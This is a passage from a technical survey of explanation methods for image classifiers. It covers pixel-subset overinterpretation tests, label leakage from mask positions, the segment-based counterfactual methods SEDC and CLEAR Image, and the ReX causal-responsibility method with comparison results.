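People label about 94% of whole images correctly. The volunteers did worse with only 5% of the pixels but still beat the 10% expected from guessing, probably because of colour, since blue dots suggest sky or sea. The networks that had chosen the pixels labelled the 5% versions about as accurately as the full photographs.

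The test used only four people, who had no practice with such images, and it did not compare the networks' pixels with randomly chosen ones. It therefore shows that a tiny photograph is nearly unreadable to untrained viewers when only 5% of its pixels are shown, but not that the pixels the networks picked are any less readable than others.

### Training a new network on the subsets

The more important objection is that the networks were trained on whole photographs, so their labels for images with 95% of the pixels filled in could be largely due to the masking, as with Jain and colleagues' blacked-out patches. The search may simply have found pixels that happen to push this particular network towards "bird".

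Carter and colleagues answered with a retraining test. They ran backward selection on every training and test image, kept the last 5% of pixels remaining on CIFAR-10 or 10% on ImageNet, and set the rest to zero. Then they trained networks from scratch on only the sparse training images and measured accuracy on the sparse test images. They also trained and tested a control group of networks on randomly chosen pixels.

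| Network and dataset | Whole images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The new networks were trained only on images with the filling, so it isn't unusual input for them. If the sparse images carried no information about the class, the networks could memorise the training set but would do no better than chance on new images. Their accuracy dropped by almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and by between 6 and 10 percentage points on ImageNet. They must therefore have used information that recurs across the dataset, and an accidental reaction of one network to grey filling can't explain the result. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remedy is largely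 better training data, because any classifier trained only for accuracy can use such signals.

The random pixels also show how much masking disturbs an ordinary network. Inception v3, trained on whole photographs, classified only 0.75% of images correctly when given a random tenth of their pixels. After training on images masked this way, it classified 64.5% correctly. The remaining pixels therefore held enough evidence to classify most of the images, but the original network could not use it in that form.

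### Information in the positions

A sparse image contains both the colours and the positions of the surviving pixels, and the search that chose those positions used the first network's answer. If the search tends to leave pixels in one arrangement for "ship" and another for "bird", a new network can learn to classify images from the arrangements alone. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had found a similar problem in methods that train one model to select features and another to predict from them, where the selection itself can encode the prediction.

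Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the pattern of masked positions and x′ the masked image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the positions are known, and the second is the information in the positions alone. The last term could offset the second, but it is zero when the positions can be recovered from the masked image, which is practically the case when every masked pixel has the same value. Retraining then measures the combined information in the values and positions.

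The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the patterns of pixel positions, without colours, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. Their patterns came from gradient-based saliency methods, so the figure doesn't apply directly to backward selection, but an effect of that size could explain much of the accuracy in the retraining test.

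Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the first network had predicted, not the true class, so that misclassified images would not reveal the right answer. However, *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation computed for the predicted class can leak that prediction, which on CIFAR-10 is the true class more than 90% of the time.

Two further results fit this reading. New networks trained on ResNet18's pixels reached about 94.9% accuracy whatever their own architecture, while those trained on ResNet20's pixels reached about 92.5%. Carter and colleagues see this as evidence that the subsets hold signals any architecture can use, but accuracy varied with the network that had chosen the pixels, as one would expect if the new networks were inferring that network's predictions from them. A second ResNet18, trained on whole photographs, labelled only 25.8% of the first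 one's subsets correctly, so networks with ordinary training do not generally recognise whatever the subsets contain. Carter and colleagues' own explanation is that CIFAR-10 offers many different patterns and each network learns some of them. The retraining test cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

The results with random pixels avoid this problem because random positions reveal nothing about the class. Accuracy of 50% from 51 random pixels, five times the rate of guessing, is the cleanest evidence that very sparse images carry real signal. The same control weakens the argument on ImageNet. A random tenth of a photograph is almost 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, effectively a coarse version of the picture, and the selected pixels did only 7 to 10 points better. The study did not test whether people could identify ImageNet subsets, so it is unclear how much of that signal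 is meaningless to them.

Retraining also doesn't show what the original network uses when it sees a whole photograph. The retrained CIFAR-10 networks scored between 21% and 42% on whole images, so they had learned something quite different from the original networks. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained and original networks may rely on different features.

Later researchers have tried to remove the leak. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selection method as leaking the label if knowing that it chose certain pixels changes the probability of the label beyond what the pixel values imply. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the masked positions hard to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses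 this replacement when it compares saliency methods.

### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tried two ways of making networks less prone to overinterpretation. They measured success by the size of the subsets, because the volunteers had recognised more images when they saw more pixels.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for a single network, but needed larger subsets than its members did. This is probably because each member responds to different pixels, and the average is confident only when the subset contains the pixels that several members respond to. Size is therefore a doubtful measure of how readable a subset is, since combining five unreadable patterns produces a larger subset that is no easier to read. The volunteers never saw the ensemble's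 subsets, so their readability was not tested.

With input dropout, each pixel has a 20% chance of being set to zero, both in training and in use. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary test images, but it rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points on images with added blur, noise and similar damage, and the subsets grew. The gain on damaged images is evidence that the networks depended less on fragile details, although some of the gain may arise because missing pixels resemble noise.

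On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold. One would expect the reverse, because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images and should have needed more pixels to reach τ. Carter and colleagues infer that relying on sparse patterns harms accuracy.

### Newer classifiers

That relation has not held up for later networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX on fifteen ImageNet classifiers and found average sufficient sets of 5% to 25% of the image, with larger sets for misclassified images. These sets only had to keep the label in first place, with no threshold on confidence, so the two studies measure somewhat different things. Even so, the results show that small sufficient sets still occur with newer architectures.

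The original study included one example from a vision transformer, and its pixel subset looked as meaningless as the others. A single image proves little, but *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) supports the broader worry that such networks rely on backgrounds. In its examples, a transformer labelled a lemon on grass "golf ball" and a tank under overhead cables "tram". Further training that shifted the network's relevance maps from the background to the object lowered one transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.5% to 80.3%. But accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, a test set designed to limit the usual biases. These gains were measured on whole photographs, so they can't be a result of how removed pixels were filled in.

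*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise avoids masking. It tested versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, on 33,000 images with altered backgrounds. One class lost 80% of its accuracy with one version and 20% with another, but mostly the same classes lost accuracy whichever version was tested. The paper attributes the effect mainly to the dataset and the classes, as Carter and colleagues did for their pixel subsets. However, a person can see and name these backgrounds, and a dependence on grass or cables is easier to establish than one on two dozen scattered dots.

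## Image segments whose removal changes the label

Carter and colleagues' subsets of scattered pixels are enough to keep a label, but masking them need not change it. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) divided an image into segments, such as an ear or a patch of sky, and searched for a small set of segments whose removal changes the label. Vermeire, Brughmans and colleagues (2022) published an expanded study under the same title.

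### The evidence counterfactual

An **evidence counterfactual** is a contrastive set made up of segments instead of single pixels. Martens and Provost had earlier applied the idea to texts, looking for words whose deletion moves a document to another category. The version for images, SEDC, works as follows:

1. Mask each segment on its own. If any of these maskings changes the label, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the combination on the list of candidates that lowered the original label's score most. Add each remaining segment to it in turn, and run the classifier on every enlarged combination.
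3. If any enlarged combination changes the label, stop. If none does, replace the combination just expanded with the enlarged ones on the list, and repeat step 2.

If removing any one of several combinations changes the label in the same round, SEDC returns the one that lowers the original label's score the most. Smaller combinations stay on the list, so the search can go back to one of them if expanding a larger combination doesn't change the label.

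On the four-region image, masking A lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.40, more than masking any other region, so the search expands A. Masking A together with either B or C changes the label. The search stops after seven maskings, having found two of the three contrastive sets without testing the third, {B, C}. Real photographs take longer to search. In a chihuahua photograph divided into 37 segments, finding a contrastive set of two segments near the nose took at least 73 runs of the classifier. Finding a set of five would take at least 175.

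Removing the segments SEDC returns always changes the label, but some of them may not be needed. SEDC guarantees minimal sets for linear models, but image classifiers are nonlinear. For these, it guarantees only that no single segment within a larger set is enough, because step 1 has tried them all. Vermeire and colleagues checked the subsets of 1,000 results and found that 195 contained a smaller set that also changed the label, on average 39% smaller. They consider the check optional because it is slow. Testing the 8,177 subsets of a 13-segment set took almost eight minutes on a laptop. All 195 results must have had at least three segments, so unneeded segments are probably more common in large sets than the overall rate suggests. Vermeire and Martens had earlier found only two such cases in 100 photographs of cats.

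### Why this label, and why not that one?

White and colleagues use a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show that a "why" question contains an implicit comparison. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that he did it because that was where the money was. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all.

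If a classifier has only two classes, an image that loses one label gets the other, so the comparison is obvious. But with a thousand classes, any of the other 999 labels can replace the original, and SEDC stops at whichever does so first. In the four-region example, masking B and C changes "ladybird" to "newt", while the sets that SEDC finds lead to other labels. Those sets help to answer "why ladybird?" but not "why ladybird rather than newt?", which requires naming the alternative before the search begins.

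The targeted variant, SEDC-T, takes that alternative as an input. At each step it expands the combination with the largest value of

score of the target label − score of the original label,

and it stops only when the target ranks first. In a photograph labelled "military uniform", the untargeted search blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, and the label became "mask". With "suit" as the target, the neck stayed visible. With "bow tie" as the target, the search blurred the ribbons and a button but left the bow tie in place.

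Naming an alternative label is most useful when the classifier is wrong, because the correct label is then the natural target. Vermeire and colleagues ran SEDC-T on 2,121 misclassified ImageNet photographs with a limit of 15 seconds each, and it reached the correct label in 86% of them. In a photograph of a beacon that the classifier labelled "missile", the search removed clouds that resemble an exhaust plume. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk, labelled "desk" or "desktop computer", which are also reasonable labels. Removing segments can take away evidence for the wrong label without adding any for the correct one. In one of the mouse photographs, masking everything except the mouse produced the label "fly".

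The choice of target also affects methods that alter an image without masking segments. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) ran five such methods with every possible target on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, average success rates ranged from 27% to 69%, and results varied enough between targets that testing only one could be misleading.

Vermeire and colleagues suggested using the explanations to improve the classifier, for instance by collecting more pictures of the confusing part. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, built segment removal into training. They pick a rival at random from the highest-scoring wrong labels, then greedily select regions so that masking them favours the rival and showing them alone favours the correct label. They weaken those regions and train on the altered image with its correct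 label, provided the network still recognises it. For a classifier built on CLIP, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. Most of this gain depended on a special mixture of fillings, without which the same choice of regions gave 72.4% and 34.8%.

### Comparison with ranked segments

Vermeire and colleagues used 200 photographs to test whether removing the segments that three older methods rank as most important also changes the label. LIME fits a linear model to randomly masked copies of the image, SHAP estimates each segment's Shapley value, and occlusion masks each segment once and records the fall in the score. All three used the same segments as SEDC, and each supplied as many top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to change the label.

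| Method | Label changes | Label changes, sets of two or more segments | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 100% | 6.57 s |
| SHAP | 44.75% | 34.49% | 33.45 s |
| Occlusion | 35.50% | 15.75% | 1.85 s |
| LIME | 29.10% | 25.67% | 27.38 s |

SEDC's perfect score is guaranteed because its search continues until the label changes, so the other methods' low scores are more informative. Occlusion does worst on larger sets because it measures each segment with all the others still visible, and a segment's importance can change once another is removed. SEDC measures the remaining segments again after each removal. It also gives the same results every time, whereas only 61% of the segments that LIME selected for an image, and 53% of those that SHAP selected, appeared in all ten repetitions.

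In the 2020 test on cats, removing LIME's top segments changed the label in 48.7% of cases, and removing SHAP's changed it in 61.9%. The exact rates depend on the images and settings.

### A contrast image from a chosen class

CLEAR Image, the method of White and colleagues, replaces segments with content from the alternative class, so it can do more than remove evidence. They demonstrated it on chest X-rays that a network had labelled "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). A generative adversarial network creates a healthy-looking version of each X-ray. Such a network learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network, which is trained to detect fakes. CLEAR Image divides both versions into the same segments and swaps healthy segments into the original. It tests every combination of up to four segments, so within that limit it can't overlook a smaller set, as SEDC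 can. With twelve segments, this takes 793 images.

Vermeire and colleagues reject such replacements because they add evidence that was never in the picture, as when pasting a zebra into a photograph changes its label to "zebra". White and colleagues object to the alternative, since a grey or blurred patch belongs to no particular class and can't be used to answer a question about one. Both objections have force. Swapping a segment may change the label because it removes old evidence or because it adds new evidence, and the swap alone doesn't show which. This is less of a problem for X-rays, because a healthy lung differs from a diseased one mainly in what is absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* also edits medical images, but starts from complete sets.

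White and colleagues argue that a list of label-changing sets is still an incomplete explanation without an equation that shows how much each segment contributes. CLEAR Image therefore fits a logistic regression to the swapped images:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

Here p is the predicted probability of the disease, and sᵢ is 1 if segment i is original and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. The weight wᵢ measures the importance of segment i. The method also reports how far the equation's prediction is from the classifier's. In one X-ray, swapping segment 4 or segment 11 alone left the classifier's probability unchanged, but swapping both reduced it to 0.43. The equation predicted 0.44, an error of 0.01.

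### Causal overdetermination

An event is **causally overdetermined** if it has several causes, each enough by itself. For example, two people might throw rocks at a window at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. The diagnosis from an X-ray can also be overdetermined, if several patches of fluid would each produce it alone. Masking just one patch then changes nothing, so a method that masks one segment at a time may rate them all as unimportant.

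CLEAR Image calls a diagnosis overdetermined when at least two segments each give a probability above 0.99 on their own in an otherwise healthy image. Each of these segments is then a sufficient set, provided that the other pixels are filled in from the healthy version and sufficiency is defined by a confidence threshold. The probability exceeds 0.99 when z is above 4.6. In one example, b is −4.9, so the fully healthy image has a probability below 0.01. Segment 9 has a weight of 11.7, which raises z to 6.8 when only that segment is original. Segment 11 also raises z above 4.6 on its own.

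A linear equation such as LIME's cannot describe this case. Each segment would need a weight of at least 0.99, so the predicted probability with both present would be almost 2. A logistic equation can give both segments large weights because its curve flattens near 1.

White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of their X-rays. They infer it from the equation, which is less direct than testing each segment on the classifier. The published method fits the equation to images with at most four swapped segments, while the claim concerns images with all segments but one swapped. The method's reported errors cover only the swaps that change the label. The 2021 preprint of White and colleagues also added randomly swapped images, which may cover more of the range. White and colleagues also say segment 9 is enough whatever the other segments contain, but this holds only if no negative weights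 bring z back below 4.6, and CLEAR Image finds segments with negative weights.

### The chest X-ray tests

The X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection. White and colleagues used 2,440 images to train and test their networks, and a hospital doctor marked the diseased regions in 95 test images. For the pointing measure, they divided each image into 49 squares and checked the squares in order of importance until they had found every marked region. The score is the share of checked squares that hit a marked region. CLEAR Image outperformed LIME, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation by an average of 27%. Grad-CAM builds a saliency map from a late layer of the network, and Extremal Perturbation is a later form of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search.

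The measure scores how well an explanation matches the regions the doctor marked, so an accurate explanation would score badly if the network relied on something outside them. CLEAR Image also had an advantage because its healthy version differed from the original only inside the lungs, which kept it from selecting anything elsewhere. Some of the 27% may reflect this restriction.

A second test used artificial images with a known rule. An image counted as diseased if its large ellipse contained a square and the image also had either a triangle or a thin-lined small ellipse. In the example White and colleagues present, CLEAR Image's equation reproduced this structure, making the square necessary but not sufficient. The method's average lead on the pointing measure was 31%. In this test the marked features do determine the correct label, though a network could still have learned a shortcut.

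Changing the label to "healthy" required swapping one segment in 17% of the X-rays, two in 30%, three in 24% and four in 24%. The remaining 5% had no solution with four or fewer swaps.

### Where the segments are cut

All these counts depend on how the image was divided. A search over segments can't return half a segment, even if half would be enough. Removing a segment that covers both a dog's ear and the wall behind it can't show which of them mattered. Splitting one patch of fluid into two segments, or joining two patches into one, can also change whether a diagnosis counts as overdetermined.

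Vermeire and colleagues compared square segments with those from two segmentation programs, quick shift and SLIC. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it, SLIC spreads centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. For the chihuahua image, quick shift gave separate segments for the nose, tongue and ears, while some SLIC segments mixed dog and background. Vermeire and colleagues chose quick shift without a test, because its segments looked most meaningful to them. The explanation included the nose with all three segmentation methods.

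CLEAR Image first outlines the areas where the original and healthy versions differ most, then divides up the rest. If no single segment changes the label, it raises the minimum segment size and tries again, until one does or too few segments remain. This makes short explanations more likely, which partly explains why 17% of the X-rays needed only one segment. The approach did better than an ordinary segmentation program on White and colleagues' measures, but they acknowledge that its segments matched the doctor's outlines imperfectly.

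Using single pixels avoids segment boundaries but can produce fragments that are hard to interpret, so *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also offers a superpixel version. Other recent methods change the content of a region. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) swaps regions with a photograph from another class, and *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to edit one concept at a time.

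### Adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a classifier, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. The search for one can be identical to the search for a counterfactual explanation. Given an image x and a desired label y, both can look for the altered image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where d measures the change to the image and d′ the distance between the classifier's output and the desired label. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularised such explanations, already noted that researchers were studying the techniques under the name "adversarial perturbations". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later identified conditions under which methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

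Browne and Swift argue in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, and that an explanation differs only because people can understand the features it changes. Freiesleben disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as an altered "3" that it classifies as a "9". He adds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, because otherwise it may include changes that made no difference to the label. By that standard, the 195 reducible sets are not quite counterfactuals.

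Freiesleben's test gives awkward results for segment removal. When Vermeire and colleagues blurred the body of a warplane, the classifier labelled the image "hummingbird". If a person can still see a plane in the blurred image, the new label is wrong, which meets Freiesleben's main condition for an adversarial example, but if nothing recognisable is left, there may be no correct label to compare the new one with.

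The practical difference is which changes the search may make. An adversarial attack can set every pixel to any value, and the logical definition of a contrastive explanation allows the same freedom within the chosen features. SEDC chooses only which segments to mask, so it can't draw a deceptive pattern, as Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks sometimes did, but the label can still change because of how the network responds to the filling. Even so, the explanation included the chihuahua's nose with every filling tried, and targeted searches on 100 chihuahua photographs consistently selected the nose and muzzle. The label after removal can be less stable. In the 2020 version of the warplane example, which used the average colour instead of blur, the new label was "wing".

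## ReX: finding a sufficient set by repeated subdivision

SEDC and LIME take their segments from a separate program and never redraw them, so a badly placed boundary affects the whole search. ReX instead cuts the image at random into four rectangles, tests which of them the classifier needs for the label, cuts those into smaller rectangles, and then repeats the process from other random cuts. This gives every pixel a score, and ReX uses the scores to build a sufficient set. Chockler and colleagues published the journal version of their account in June 2026, but according to ReX's *Background information* page, the tool was called DeepCover in 2020 and DC-Causal in 2021.

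### A causal model with two layers

ReX is based on the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define when one particular event causes another. The theory describes a situation using variables, with equations that determine each variable's value from others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, and the remaining equations then determine the values the other variables would take.

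For an image classifier, a model of this kind needs only two layers and does not include the network's own layers. The first layer consists of the mask variables described earlier, which record whether each pixel is visible or masked. The second is a single output variable, O, which is 1 if the classifier gives the masked image the same label as the original image and 0 otherwise.

In this model, suppose the filling covers the whole image and the classifier gives it a different label, so O is 0. Chockler and colleagues prove that S is a sufficient set exactly when masking S is an actual cause of the missing label. In that case, revealing all of S restores the label, but revealing only part of it does not.

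Halpern's definition of a cause normally has another clause, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the simple test of whether the bottle would have survived without it. It passes if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The clause is unnecessary for mask variables, because masking one pixel never masks or reveals another.

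### Whether pixels are causally independent

That simplification depends on causal independence, which means that setting some variables does not change the others. Chockler and Halpern assume this for pixels but admit that it is generally untrue in practice. For example, they write that if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They accept the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to extract, and they suggest studying the causal structure among pixels in future work.

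The journal version defends independence more firmly, as an accurate description of images and not just a convenient approximation. The pixels of the cat's ear and eye are correlated because the same cat produced both, but neither group affects the other. Covering the ear, either by editing the picture or by placing an object in front of the cat, leaves the pixels of the eye unchanged.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different variables. Chockler and Halpern's variables are the colour and intensity of each pixel, which depend on the scene in front of the camera. In the journal version, each variable is only whether a pixel is masked. Whoever runs the test decides that, so the variables are independent by construction. The network may still not respond sensibly to a partly masked image, but that is the separate problem of unnatural images. Chockler and colleagues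 also allow an exception for networks claimed to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then derive the label from them.

### Two rules for responsibility

Responsibility measures how much a pixel contributes to the label. In the journal version's definition,

responsibility of a pixel = 1 / (size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it),

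and a pixel that belongs to no sufficient set has a responsibility of 0. Sufficient sets are minimal, so a pixel can't gain credit by joining a set that works without it. On the four-region image, counting regions instead of pixels, A has a responsibility of 1 because {A} is a sufficient set. B and C have 1/2 each because of {B, C}, and D has 0.

Chockler and colleagues' description of the algorithm gives a different rule. The responsibility of a region R is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that can be masked so that the image keeps its original label while R is visible but loses it when R is masked too.

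| Region | Smallest sufficient set | Responsibility by set size | Regions to mask first | Responsibility by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | 1 | B or C | 1/2 |
| B | {B, C} | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| C | {B, C} | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| D | none | 0 | no choice works | 0 |

With all four regions visible, masking A alone does not change the label "ladybird". Once B is masked, masking A too changes the label, so k is 1 and the counting rule gives A a score of 1/2. A scores higher under the set-size rule because that rule considers only that A needs no other region, whereas the counting rule lowers A's score because B and C can replace it. The paper's pseudocode also omits the condition that masking R must change the label. Without that condition, all four regions, including D, would get the same score.

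A worked example in the paper indicates that the set-size rule is the intended one. In the example, the label requires two of the four rectangles together, and each of the two receives a responsibility of 0.5, as that rule implies. The counting rule would give each of them 1, because masking either one alone removes the label.

The tool's documentation also fits the set-size rule better. On ReX's *resp_maps* page, the responsibility function takes one masked image at a time, whereas the counting rule has to compare two, one with the region and one without it. The *mutant* page lists a length for each masked image, presumably the number of visible rectangles. But the function that updates the scores uses every masked image that keeps the label. If each of those adds credit for all its visible rectangles, D would get some for appearing in {B, C, D}, which keeps "ladybird" without needing D.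 Neither rule allows this, and *3D ReX* (2025), which adapts the method to three-dimensional brain scans, also gives no responsibility to parts that contribute nothing.

The choice of scoring rule can change the explanation, because ReX restores pixels in the order of their scores. Scoring by set size puts A first, and A alone brings back "ladybird". Scoring by counting gives A, B and C the same score. If B then came first and A second, the search would return {A, B}, although A is enough.

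### The search

With its default settings, ReX works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of these rectangles, masking the others. There are 15 combinations, but one is the whole image, so 14 runs are enough.
3. Score the rectangles, and choose the combination with the smallest area among those that keep the label.
4. Cut each rectangle of that combination into four, and test and score the new pieces in the same way.
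5. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels, when all four have the same responsibility, or when no combination keeps the label.
6. Repeat from a new random cut until there are 20 sets of scores. Divide the responsibility of each final piece evenly among its pixels, and average the results.

The combination chosen in step 4 may consist of two or three rectangles that keep the label only when all of them are visible. ReX therefore subdivides them one at a time, leaving the others visible. A rectangle gains no extra responsibility from being left visible while another is subdivided.

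If the regions in the four-region image are equal in size, the search would continue inside A and leave B and C undivided. It could find finer detail in B and C only by starting from a different cut. ReX's *Configuration* page describes options for keeping more combinations in the queue, and warns that keeping all of them may slow the tool considerably.

A single starting cut can also be uninformative. If the important part of a picture lies exactly in the centre, each of the four rectangles contains a corner of it, and all four may receive the same score. Chockler and colleagues illustrate the effect of repetition with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one round the scores form a crude block pattern. Further rounds produce two peaks, one on each side of the person, and by the hundredth round the higher peak lies around the rear tyre. The rear tyre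 alone is enough for the classifier to output "bus". An alternative set around the front tyre also needs a small rectangle from the rear one.

The search assumes that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie inside the rectangles with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if important pixels were surrounded by unimportant ones, but they report no such case and attribute this to the continuity of images. Carter and colleagues' two dozen scattered dots suggest that a network might be confident on scattered pixels that no small group of rectangles contains, and ReX would be unlikely to find such a set. When ReX returns a compact patch, the patch is compact partly because of how ReX searches.

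### The number of classifier runs

Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX runs the classifier O(2^s · n · N) times, which means at most a fixed multiple of 2^s · n · N. Here s is the number of pieces in each cut, n is the number of pixels in the image, and N is the number of starting cuts. Since s is always 4 and N doesn't depend on the image, the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

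For an image of 50,176 pixels and 20 starting cuts, the product is about 16 million. That figure allows for a search that cuts the whole image down to single pixels, which the default settings avoid. If one rectangle kept the label in every round and had a quarter of the area of the previous one, it would be smaller than ten pixels after seven rounds. At 14 runs per round, 20 starting cuts would take 1,960 runs. A search takes more runs when the label depends on several rectangles at once.

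Chockler and colleagues say that using more than four pieces per cut would gain little, because repeated subdivision creates finer pieces anyway. Four pieces also give only fifteen combinations, few enough for a network to process in one batch.

### From scores to a sufficient set

The scores are averages over different subdivisions of the image, and ReX has never run the classifier on the highest-scoring pixels together. It therefore restores pixels in order of score, highest first and ten at a time by default, until the classifier outputs the original label again.

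The result is certain to keep the label, but it may include pixels the label doesn't need. Restoring ten at a time can add up to nine unnecessary pixels in the last step, and a pixel restored early, like B in the set {A, B}, may become redundant once later ones are restored. ReX doesn't go back to remove such pixels. It therefore lacks the guarantee of Carter and colleagues' original backward selection that removing any single pixel would make the set insufficient.

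The ReX manual calls these sets minimal, while the journal version describes them as very close to minimal on real images. The evidence is that they are smaller than the sets from other tools, which does not show how close they are to the smallest possible size. Chockler and colleagues also argue that ReX's sets are already so small that shrinking them further would serve no purpose. For simpler classifiers, a tool's explanations can be compared with the exact answer. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) computes this answer for classifiers defined by Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not", and uses it to score explanation tools, including B-ReX, an adaptation of ReX to tabular data.

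Some sufficient sets are extremely small. For a ladybird photograph in the manual, the set covers 0.0399% of the image, which is 20 pixels on a 224 by 224 grid, or two steps of ten. The network's confidence on such sets is often very low. The *Configuration* page warns that a set that keeps the label when the network processes 64 images at a time can lose it when the network processes one, because of tiny rounding differences. Users can require a minimum confidence to avoid this, but the set will be larger.

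According to the same page, the default filling is 0, and ReX applies it after normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values that a network expects. Normalisation for ImageNet networks subtracts the dataset's average colour, so 0 stands for that average colour rather than black.

For some labels, methods that rank pixels and then restore them in order, including ReX, have no useful ranking to follow. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that finds no tumour in a brain scan. Since a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, every part of the scan matters equally to that result. They suggest explaining it with a grid of dark patches, spaced so closely that no tumour large enough for the network to recognise could fit between them.

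### Set sizes on three networks

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools. Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, belong to types described earlier. RISE runs the classifier on randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average confidence when that pixel is visible. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients while moving gradually from the filling to the full image, and NoiseTunnel smooths its result by adding noise to the image. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network layer by layer.

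None of these tools returns a minimal sufficient set, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's extraction rule to each tool's scores, restoring pixels in score order until the classifier gave the original label again. The table gives the average size of the resulting sets as a share of the image. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large are convolutional networks, ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, and VOC2012 is a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

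| Tool | ResNet50, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, VOC2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 22.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 71.5% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 27.7% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 40.5% |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 11.2% | 49.9% |
| LRP | 27.5% | not run | not run |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 13.9% | 50.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 56.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 66.9% |

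On VOC2012, ReX's sets for the transformer averaged 22.1% of the image, about five times the 4.3% for ResNet50. Every tool Chockler and colleagues ran on the transformer produced large sets, which suggests that the difference comes from the network. Grad-CAM's 71.5% may be a special case, because its map comes from a convolutional layer.

Using one extraction rule makes the sizes comparable, but it also favours ReX. ReX gives high scores to pixels that belong to small sufficient sets, and the test measures how small a sufficient set each method's scores produce. GradientSHAP's scores estimate average contributions, and its users would not normally extract a set from them this way. The comparison is good evidence that ReX does what it was built to do, but weaker evidence that the other maps poorly explain what they were meant to explain.

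The tools also ran with their default settings. Chockler and colleagues take KernelSHAP's results as a sign that it isn't a natural fit for images, but they did not test whether other settings would have improved the results.

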